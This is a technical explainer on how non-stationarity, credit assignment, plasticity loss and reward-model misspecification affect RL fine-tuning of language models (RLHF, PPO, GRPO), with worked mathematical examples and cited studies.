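# Non-stationarity and credit assignment in reinforcement learning, and their effect on RLHF training

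## How reinforcement learning is used to fine-tune language models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Researchers developed it largely on games, simulated robots and control problems. Since about 2019, they have also applied it to large language models already trained to predict text, to make their answers more useful. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release.

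Two difficulties in reinforcement learning are much older than language models. The first, non-stationarity, arises because a learner's behavior changes as it improves, which changes the data it learns from next. The second, credit assignment, is the problem of working out which earlier actions earned a reward that arrives late. Both are plausible causes of several common failures in RLHF training.

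### States, actions and rewards in a language model

A language model writes its response to a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the *state* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. Here the policy is the language model itself, and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. When the response is finished, a scorer gives the whole response a number, called the *reward*. In the simplest setup, this is the only reward, with none for individual tokens along the way.

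The *return* from a given point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, but RLHF practitioners almost never do. Lambert explains that the score belongs to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit. Every token in the example therefore has the same return, 0.8.

The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the average return the policy would get if it finished the response from that state many times. The *advantage* of an action is how much higher the average return is after taking that action than the value of the state. If completions of "Opportunity cost is the" score 0.6 on average and completions of "Opportunity cost is the value" score 0.7, the token "value" has an advantage of 0.1. If completions with "price" in the same position average 0.4, the advantage of "price" is −0.2.

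These averages can't be observed during training. The scorer gives the finished response a single score, here 0.8, and any more detailed values are estimates.

### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. Write $x$ for a prompt from a dataset $D$, $y$ for a response and $R(x,y)$ for its score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(x,y) \right]$$

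The weights $\theta$ enter this formula only through the probabilities of the responses, so the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) is a sum over all possible responses of $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute that sum. But the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and this substitution turns the sum back into an average over sampled responses, which is easy to approximate:

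$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The second step holds because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

The policy gradient method samples a response, scores it, and moves the weights in the direction that makes each of its tokens more likely in context, by an amount proportional to the score. A negative score makes the tokens less likely. Because the probabilities over the vocabulary must add up to one, raising the probability of a sampled token lowers the combined probability of the other tokens by the same amount. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm built on the policy gradient.

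Both classical difficulties, non-stationarity and credit assignment, appear in the formula. The average runs over responses from the *current* policy, so samples drawn before a weight update no longer give the correct gradient after it. The same $R(x,y)$ also multiplies the gradient term for every token, so a clear definition in the first sentence and a factual error in the third receive the same weight.

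The estimate is also noisy. If all scores lie between 7 and 9, every sampled token gets a large upward push, and the useful information sits in the small differences between pushes. The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$ from the score. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the term it adds averages out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

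The argument holds as long as $b(s)$ does not depend on the token sampled at that point. With a baseline of 8, the update raises the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response that scores 9, with a weight of 1, and lowers those in a response that scores 7, with the same weight. The expected gradient is unchanged, but a small batch gives a much steadier estimate of it.

A running average of past rewards can serve as the baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, prefer the mean score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Another option is the value $V(s)$, which makes the multiplier on each token an estimate of that token's advantage. This could allow each token to be judged separately, but it requires a way to obtain $V$.

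### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work followed. The team at OpenAI started from GPT-3 and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model follows instructions fairly well. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and a frozen copy of it becomes the *reference policy*.

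Next came the human comparisons. Labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The team then trained a *reward model*, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

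$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Fitting the reward model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[ \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big) \right]$$

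Adding the same number to every score does not change the reward model's loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The reward model's score, which training goes on to maximise, is a rough proxy for human preference. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. That accuracy is respectable given how often people disagree.

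The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

The first term is the proxy reward. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the policy in training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. This KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

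Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the process can be repeated by collecting new comparisons on the newest policy and fitting a new reward model, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models. The reward model was therefore trained mainly on text unlike the text it would have to score by the end of reinforcement learning.

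The last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that takes several small steps on each batch of responses and clips the update when a token's probability has moved too far. PPO uses four networks, each usually a large language model.

| Network | What it does | Updated during this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
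| Reward model | Scores the finished response | No |
| Value network (critic) | Predicts the expected final reward from each partial response | Yes |

PPO gets its baseline $V(s)$ from a value network. It trains this network alongside the policy, on the policy's own responses, so the network's target changes during training.

### Each token as an action, or the whole response as one

The example above treated each token as an action. This makes the task a Markov decision process, a chain of states in which each state depends on the previous state and the action taken there. Text is an unusually simple case because the next state is just the previous one with a token appended, so nothing in the environment is random or unknown.

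One can also treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action with a single reward. This is called a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, where each pull of the lever gives one payout. Ahmadian and colleagues argue for this view because the reward model scores only complete responses, so partial responses have no true rewards to model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* notes the drawback that feedback is sparse, with only one number for an entire episode. *DPO Meets PPO (2024)* argues against the bandit view because a policy over whole sentences fails to capture how a language model generates text, and because token-level rewards have advantages that a sentence-level reward lacks.

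A language model's response can be treated as a single action or as a sequence of actions, one per token. The two views give the same gradient if every token gets the same multiplier, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradients can differ when tokens get different weights, whether from a value network, a per-token KL penalty, or a reward that arrives partway through the response. In practice, the two views are often mixed. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment" and in the same paragraph add a KL penalty at each token and describe a value network.

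### Learned rewards and checked answers

Much of the recent evidence about training failures comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method closely related to RLHF that replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the response and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of unit tests. Responses such as an explanation of opportunity cost are still usually scored with a learned reward, because clarity and helpfulness are matters of judgement that can't be checked this way.

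The optimisation is otherwise much the same, except that many practitioners who train on verifiable rewards turn off the KL penalty, and many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. GRPO has no value network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then assigns the result to every token in that response.

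Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, and Lambert writes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still go through large amounts of RLHF. Findings from one kind of training can be applied to the other, but only with care. For example, researchers can use a run with a maths checker to study what happens when the training data changes with the policy, or when one score covers thousands of tokens, but not how a reward model fitted to human choices goes wrong, because the run doesn't use one.

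### What goes wrong

The failure people most associate with RLHF is *overoptimization*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Ouyang's team gave this as their reason for adding the KL penalty, and Ahmadian and colleagues report that the text loses coherence without a penalty. Something similar can happen without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's catalogue of failed runs with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

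Other runs collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes (2026)* studies reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards and a bonus for brevity. It defines collapse as average reasoning length dropping below a floor (500 tokens on one maths benchmark) while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. In its experiments, any penalty on the length of *wrong* answers, however small, made training unstable. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removed that failure, although some runs still degenerated at random.

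Response length can also change unintentionally during training. Early RLHF systems tended to produce longer answers for marginal gains in preference. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough (2026)*, which used other language models as graders, found that average response length grew from roughly 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial questions to about 4,900 on both, whichever grader supplied the reward. None of those runs had an effective KL penalty. In a separate run on medical questions, response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49.

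A value network can make a policy worse. In RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model, Ahmadian's team found that the reward fell steadily as they made PPO rely more on its value network's predictions. Ouyang and colleagues had already found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor choice for the value network, so they used one with 6 billion parameters.

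Finally, learning can stall. With pass-or-fail rewards and GRPO, this can happen when every response in a group fails or every one passes. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Verma devotes one chapter to this "advantage collapse" and another to runs that were stable but did not learn. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis (2026)* lists non-stationarity among the inherent traits of reinforcement learning, but the triggers it names for stagnant rewards, runaway KL divergence and outright divergence of training are small inconsistencies in numerical precision, in the synchronisation of weights between machines, and in configuration.

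At least three other things could cause the damage: a reward that was wrong from the start, a badly designed penalty, or a software fault. The remedies offer one way to tell how much of the damage comes from non-stationarity, where the policy changes its own data, and how much comes from credit assignment, where a late score cannot be divided among the tokens that earned it. Fresher samples and an updated reward model should help if non-stationarity is the cause, and finer-grained rewards should help if credit assignment is. The test is imperfect because some remedies work for more than one reason. For instance, keeping the policy close to its starting point slows the shift in its data and also limits the harm that a bad reward can do.

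## How a changing policy changes its own training data

A reinforcement learner's data keep changing during training, even if the game or simulated robot stays the same, whereas an image classifier trains on the same labelled pictures throughout. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three sources of this non-stationarity.

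The training data change as the policy improves, partly because the policy visits different states. An untrained policy in a maze wanders near the entrance, so its early data describe that area. A better policy gets further, and more of its data come from rooms the network has not trained on. State values also change because they depend on the current policy. A state's value rises when the policy gets better at acting in the states that follow.

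The remaining source is bootstrapping, which means using the learner's own predictions to build its training targets. Many algorithms train the value network by pulling its prediction for a state towards

$$r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}),$$

the reward just received plus the network's prediction for the next state. Every update changes the weights $\phi$, which changes the targets for other states. The targets therefore drift even if the policy stays frozen.

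PPO breaks this continuous drift into stages. It collects a batch of data, makes several passes over it (called epochs), then discards it and collects another. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes each new batch as a different supervised learning problem, which PPO works on for a fixed number of updates before moving to the next.

These sudden replacements can upset the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This keeps the typical step close to 1, before multiplying by the learning rate, however large the gradients are. But the two averages have different memories. With the usual settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the top one covers roughly the last ten steps and the bottom one roughly the last thousand. Ellis's team worked out what happens if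 the gradient suddenly becomes $k$ times larger after a long quiet period. With these settings, the size of the $n$th step after the jump is

$$u_n = \frac{k - (k-1)\,0.9^{n}}{\sqrt{k^2 - (k^2-1)\,0.999^{n}}}.$$

For a very large $k$, this is about 3.2 on the first step and peaks at about 6.6 after a dozen steps, because the average in the numerator adjusts much faster than the one in the denominator.

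One remedy is to reset Adam's step counter each time the training objective changes, while keeping its running averages. On ten Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that learns values and has no separate policy network, this raised the human-normalised score from 28.8% to 65.7%. Resetting the averages as well gave only 23.5%. Resetting the counter alone also improved PPO's performance. Some of the harm attributed to non-stationarity therefore comes from using an optimizer designed for a fixed objective.

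### A critic that lags behind its policy

A small example shows when an out-of-date value network, or critic, does damage. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The policy starts by choosing the better action half the time, and the critic correctly predicts a value of 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the better action to 0.8, which makes the true value 0.8, but the critic still predicts 0.5.

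| Action | Reward | Estimated advantage (critic predicts 0.5) | True advantage (value is 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

All the estimates are wrong by 0.3, yet the average policy gradient is still right. Let a single weight $\theta$ control the policy, with the probability of the good action equal to $\sigma(\theta) = 0.8$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ for the good action and $-0.8$ for the bad one. With a baseline of $b$, the expected gradient is

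$$0.8 \cdot (1-b) \cdot 0.2 \;+\; 0.2 \cdot (0-b) \cdot (-0.8) \;=\; 0.16\,(1-b) + 0.16\,b \;=\; 0.16.$$

The baseline cancels, so a lagging critic affects only the variance of the estimate. A poor baseline usually adds variance, although in this example it happens to reduce it: the variance of a single sample is 0.0144 with the stale baseline and 0.0576 with the correct value. (A baseline of 0.2 would remove the variance entirely. The value of a state is a convenient baseline, but it isn't always the best one.)

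The cancellation works because the same number is subtracted whichever action the policy takes. Bootstrapping breaks the cancellation. For example, we can add an earlier state with two actions. "Enter" gives no reward and leads to the state in the table, while "leave" ends the episode with a reward of 0.6. Entering is better, since it leads to an average return of 0.8. A learner that waits for the full return will find that average over many episodes. A learner that bootstraps scores "enter" with the critic's stale prediction of 0.5, so "leave" scores higher.

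With each action equally likely, the true gradient on "enter" is $0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.05$, and the bootstrapped one is $0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot (0.5 - 0.6) = -0.025$, which has the wrong sign. Collecting more samples reduces the variance of the bootstrapped estimate but doesn't correct its sign. The error also trains the policy to enter less often, which leaves less data for correcting the critic's prediction that caused it.

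### Why small steps are safer

A standard result called the performance difference lemma gives the exact gain from replacing an old policy $\pi$ with a new one $\pi'$:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[ \sum_{t} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The new policy's average total reward exceeds the old policy's by the average sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions, computed with the *old* policy's values. To see why, note that the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ on average. Summing over an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^\pi(s_0)$. The average total reward under the new policy is $J(\pi')$, and the average of $V^\pi(s_0)$ is $J(\pi)$.

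In the two-action example, the old advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the new policy chooses the good action 80% of the time. The lemma gives $0.8 \cdot 0.5 - 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.3$, which equals the rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

The average is over states the *new* policy visits, but the learner only has data from the old one. A shortcut is to use the old policy's states, assuming they are similar enough. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) traces PPO's objective back to Kakade and Langford (2002), who used this shortcut to guarantee improvement for policies that stay close together.

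In one version of the argument, the two policies' choices differ with probability at most $\alpha$ in any state. The old policy's advantages average zero under the old policy, so under the new one their average is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ in size in any state, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. After $t$ actions, the chance that the two policies have chosen different actions at least once is at most $t\alpha$. The error at each step is at most twice the product of these two bounds, so the total error over an episode of $T$ steps is at most $2T^2\alpha^2 A_{\max}$.

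As the step size $\alpha$ shrinks, the predicted gain falls in proportion to $\alpha$ and the error in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step improves the policy if the predicted gain is positive. The $T^2$ factor in the error is a worst case, but it suggests that long episodes call for more caution. PPO clips its updates to keep steps small with little computation.

### The deadly triad

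Value estimates can grow without limit when training combines bootstrapping, function approximation (predicting values with a network whose weights are shared between states) and off-policy data. Textbooks call this combination the "deadly triad".

A system with one weight is enough to show it. State A leads to state B, B leads to the end, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The "network" has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for A and $2w$ for B. Starting from $w = 1$, the bootstrapped target for A is B's prediction, which is 2. An update with learning rate $\eta$ raises $w$ to

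$$w + \eta\,(2w - w) = (1+\eta)\,w.$$

This also raises the prediction for B, so the target moves further away. If the data contain many visits to A and few to B, $w$ grows forever.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this. With full returns, the target for A is zero. With a separate table entry for each state, updating A's value doesn't change B's. With on-policy data, every visit to A is followed by a visit to B, where the target is zero and the update is $2\eta(0 - 2w) = -4\eta w$. This outweighs the $+\eta w$ update from A, so $w$ shrinks towards its correct value, zero. PPO trains on data from its own recent policy, so its data is only slightly off-policy.

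### Networks that stop learning

Non-stationary training causes problems with the targets, and it can also damage the network itself. After long training on changing data, a network may become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses something it had already learned.

Igl and colleagues tested for lasting damage without reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 images for 2,500 epochs and altered the training data during the first 1,000. In one version, the dataset started small and grew. In another, all the labels started wrong and were gradually corrected. In a third, the wrong labels also changed every epoch. The last 1,500 epochs used the full, correct data. Final accuracy on the training images hardly suffered, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower and did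 not recover.

Their explanation is that the network keeps using features it learned early on. To check, they trained networks on a fixed, partly corrupted dataset and then on the clean one. Early features that were nearly useless for the clean task (about 30% accuracy) did little harm. Features that were fairly good (around 60%) markedly lowered the final result, presumably because the network built on them instead of replacing them. The networks' good recovery from useless features is also evidence that dead neurons weren't the main cause in this experiment.

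In the reinforcement learning experiments, a fresh network periodically learned to imitate the current PPO agent and then replaced it. The fresh network copied the agent's behavior without going through its earlier training. This improved results on a maze-like task and on several video games with unseen test levels. In one of the games, Climber, the score rose on the test levels but not on the training levels, which fits the image experiment.

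Moalla's team looked for more severe damage. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo suite, using two activation functions for each robot task and five random seeds per configuration. They also varied the number of epochs per batch because they reasoned that more passes would make the network fit each temporary dataset more closely.

The two main measures were feature rank and capacity loss. *Feature rank* is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. A low rank means that the network represents different states in nearly the same way. *Capacity loss* measures plasticity directly. It is the error that remains after a saved copy of the network gets a fixed amount of training to fit an arbitrary new target.

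The policy network's feature rank declined in five of the six Atari games and seven of the eight robot configurations. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. With more epochs, the decline came sooner, but performance collapsed at every setting when training ran long enough. In the Atari game Phoenix, the value network still had a high rank when the policy failed, so a bad value network did not cause the failure.

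The collapsed policies' actions were highly random, which people often take as a healthy sign of exploration, but the action probabilities were the same in every state. All the neurons in the last hidden layer had become inactive, so the output depended only on the bias terms after it.

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent large changes in the policy, but it didn't help here because it only removes the incentive to keep changing an action's probability at a state in the batch once that probability has moved far enough. Updates at other states can still change that probability. This interference is mostly small when the features are rich, and it becomes a problem when the feature rank falls.

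Moalla and colleagues show this with two states, $x$ and $y$, which the network represents by the single numbers $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y) = \alpha\phi(x)$, where $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size above. With two actions, the policy depends on $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\,\phi(s)$. An update at $x$ changes $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ by an amount proportional to $\phi(x)$, so it shifts the policy at $y$ by an amount proportional to $\alpha\,\phi(x)^2$. If $\alpha$ is positive, updates at $x$ keep raising the probability at $y$ after clipping has switched off $y$'s own updates. If $\alpha$ is negative, updates at each state undo progress at the other.

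The Atari runs fit this explanation near the collapse, when probabilities moved far outside the clipping range. In runs with healthy features, feature quality did not correlate significantly with how far probabilities moved outside that range. The link between poor features and failed clipping is therefore well supported for the final stage of a collapse, but less so for the long decline before it.

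The strongest evidence that features matter is that the collapses disappeared in two of the Atari games when Moalla's team penalized changes in the last hidden layer between one batch and the next. Resetting Adam's averages helped in some cases but did not prevent collapse. Sharing most layers between the policy and the critic helped in games with frequent rewards and hurt in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the team hid 90% of the rewards.

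The networks were small, though, and none used Transformers or normalization layers, which are both standard in language models. Varying the number of epochs also doesn't isolate the effect of non-stationarity, because it changes how much the network overfits each batch.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of algorithms that store all past experience in a replay buffer. After $k$ episodes, the newest episode makes up only $1/k$ of the buffer. If the network had already fitted the previous buffer, the part of the gradient that comes from new data shrinks as $1/k$, and learning becomes very slow. Giving recent samples more weight offsets this, and it improved three such algorithms in the paper's experiments. The analysis leaves out changes in the bootstrapped targets, which also contribute to the gradient. It also has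 little bearing on PPO, which trains only on the newest batch.

Other findings suggest that plasticity loss depends heavily on the design of the network and the policy. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that small networks with the recent SimBa design kept their plasticity throughout training, while large, densely connected ones showed clear signs of losing it. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PPO with continuous actions, the amount of random variation in the policy's actions significantly affected how much plasticity the policy lost.

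### Plasticity in language models

Language models can lose plasticity too, at least in other kinds of training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding the embedding table) on eight languages in rotation, switching after every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

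At first, most of the larger models got better at picking up Vietnamese, as one might hope. Eventually every model got worse at it. The turning point came later for larger models. With $P$ parameters, it arrived after roughly

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Extended well beyond the sizes they tested, the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

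Three models trained on all eight languages mixed from the start, so that the data never shifted, also lost plasticity. The largest fell below its starting point after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns. So changing data may speed up the loss, but long training is enough to cause it. If the formula holds, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on more than 9 trillion tokens could already be past its turning point before RLHF begins.

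Supervised fine-tuning can cause something similar. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs, then applied reinforcement learning with task rewards, not human preferences. The two versions began reinforcement learning with almost the same accuracy on a maths benchmark (15.2% and 15.8%), but the overtrained 32-epoch version improved much less.

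The overtrained model was also far more certain of its tokens. Its average entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other version. This certainty may be part of the problem, because a model that writes nearly the same answer every time has few different answers to compare. But the overtrained model also had larger gradients during reinforcement learning while its weights moved less, which suggests that something else was wrong too. Averaging its weights with those of the original model and resetting selected neurons restored much of the benefit. The damage came from repeating a fixed dataset, before the policy had begun to generate its own data.

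A third set of measurements comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted dormant neurons, whose activity barely varies between tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the proportion of dormant neurons rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps. In a Qwen model of the same size, it went from 15% to 44% in 40 steps, fell to 23%, rose to 36% and finished at 26%. The increase was not monotonic in either model, although the paper describes it that way, and the Qwen figures look more like large swings than a steady rise.

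Dormant neurons are an indirect measure of a network's ability to learn, and researchers define them in different ways. In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) compare a neuron's average activity with the average for its layer. Hernandez-Garcia's team found that the share of dormant neurons stopped rising in one of their smallest models while the model's ability to learn kept getting worse.

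In a more direct test in the DPO paper, a Llama model trained 200 times on one small batch before seeing the rest of the data, and its maths performance never recovered. This is good evidence that overfitting early data can do lasting harm, but repeating a batch 200 times is very different from normal RLHF, which keeps drawing new responses from the current policy. The collapse Moalla described is therefore a possible explanation for a failed RLHF run, but it shouldn't be the default. A practitioner who suspects it could measure feature rank and test saved copies of the policy on a new task, as researchers did in these other settings.

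### What still changes in RLHF

Much of the training data that changes with the policy in a game or a robot simulation stays fixed in RLHF. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a training objective for verifiable rewards in which the prompts come from a fixed dataset and only the responses come from the policy. RLHF has the same structure, but a learned model scores the responses.

| Part of the problem | Games and simulated robots | RLHF |
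|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Often fixed or random | Prompts from a fixed dataset |
| Effect of an action | Can be random and unknown | Adds one known token to the text |
| Reward for a given behavior | Usually fixed | Fixed while the reward model is frozen, apart from the KL penalty |
| Starting policy | Usually random | Already writes fluent, relevant text |
| States visited later on | Change with the policy | Partial responses change with the policy |
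| Correct values | Change with the policy | Change with the policy |

A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already produces reasonable answers to most prompts, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it produces each kind. By contrast, a random policy in a maze has to discover most of the maze during training.

If the whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, and the policy has no influence over which states appear. The performance difference lemma then loses its main complication. Since old and new policies face exactly the same prompts, the gain can be written in terms of responses from the old policy without any approximation:

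$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, A^{\pi}(x,y) \right]$$

This holds if the old policy gives some probability to every response the new one might write. But the fraction is a product over all the tokens in the response. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the fraction is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. A few responses can then dominate the estimate. Treating the response as one action removes the shift in states, but the same change in behavior makes the weights very uneven.

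The policy's responses still change during training, and so do the partial responses on which a value network has to make predictions. The correct values of those partial responses change too, even if the reward model doesn't. In the earlier example, completions of "Opportunity cost is the" scored 0.7 on average after "value" and 0.4 after "price". If those are the only two options and the policy picks "value" two-thirds of the time, the partial response is worth 0.6. If the policy later picks "value" nine times in ten, the partial response is worth 0.67. A value network that still predicts 0.6 is lagging, like the critic in the two-action example. Whether this lag only changes the variance of the update or also biases it depends on how much the algorithm bootstraps. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it has no value network.

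The KL penalty also changes during training because it depends on the current policy. For each token, it is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.1 and training raises this to 0.4, the penalty on that token rises from zero to $1.39\beta$. The same response to the same prompt then gets a lower total reward than at the start of training, even though the reward model has not changed.

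With pass-or-fail rewards and GRPO, the prompts that contribute to training change even if the prompt set is fixed, because a prompt whose responses all get the same score provides no learning signal. With eight responses per prompt, this happens less than 1% of the time at a 50% success rate and about 66% of the time at 95%. As the model improves, easy prompts contribute less often and harder ones supply a growing share of the gradient.

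The opposite can happen earlier in training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of training with verifiable rewards, found that sampling from the current policy disproportionately reinforced problems the model could already solve. Learning on those problems interfered with others and reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The policy's early successes determined which problems it learned from most, so the classical feedback loop occurred even though the prompts never changed.

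As the policy changes during RLHF, its responses look less and less like those in the reward model's training data, a complication that doesn't arise with a maths checker.

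## Why a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves

A frozen reward model gives a given response the same score throughout training. Its average error can still grow because training changes which responses the policy writes, and the error is averaged over those responses.

Suppose the quality of an explanation depends only on its length. Let $z$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let the true quality be $4z - z^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The supervised model writes responses of up to 200 words, with all lengths equally common. The reward model can only learn a straight-line relation between length and score. The least-squares line for the true quality of those responses is $2z + \tfrac{2}{3}$.

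| Length (words) | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 3 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 0 | 8.7 |

Suppose a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, while actual quality rises with length up to 200 words and falls from 200 to 400. If the policy's original responses are all at most 200 words long, the reward model ranks every pair of them correctly and would get 100% on a held-out test. If reinforcement learning then moves the policy to responses of 200 to 400 words, the same reward model ranks every pair wrongly.

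More comparisons between short responses would not help, because the best straight line through them would still have a slope of 2. For responses spread evenly around an average length of $m$ hundred words, the best slope is $4 - 2m$, which is 2 for an average of 100 words, 0 for 200 and −2 for 300. A reward model that could fit a curve would recover the true formula from just the short responses. The failure therefore comes from the combination of a policy that has moved and a reward model that is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the true reward everywhere.

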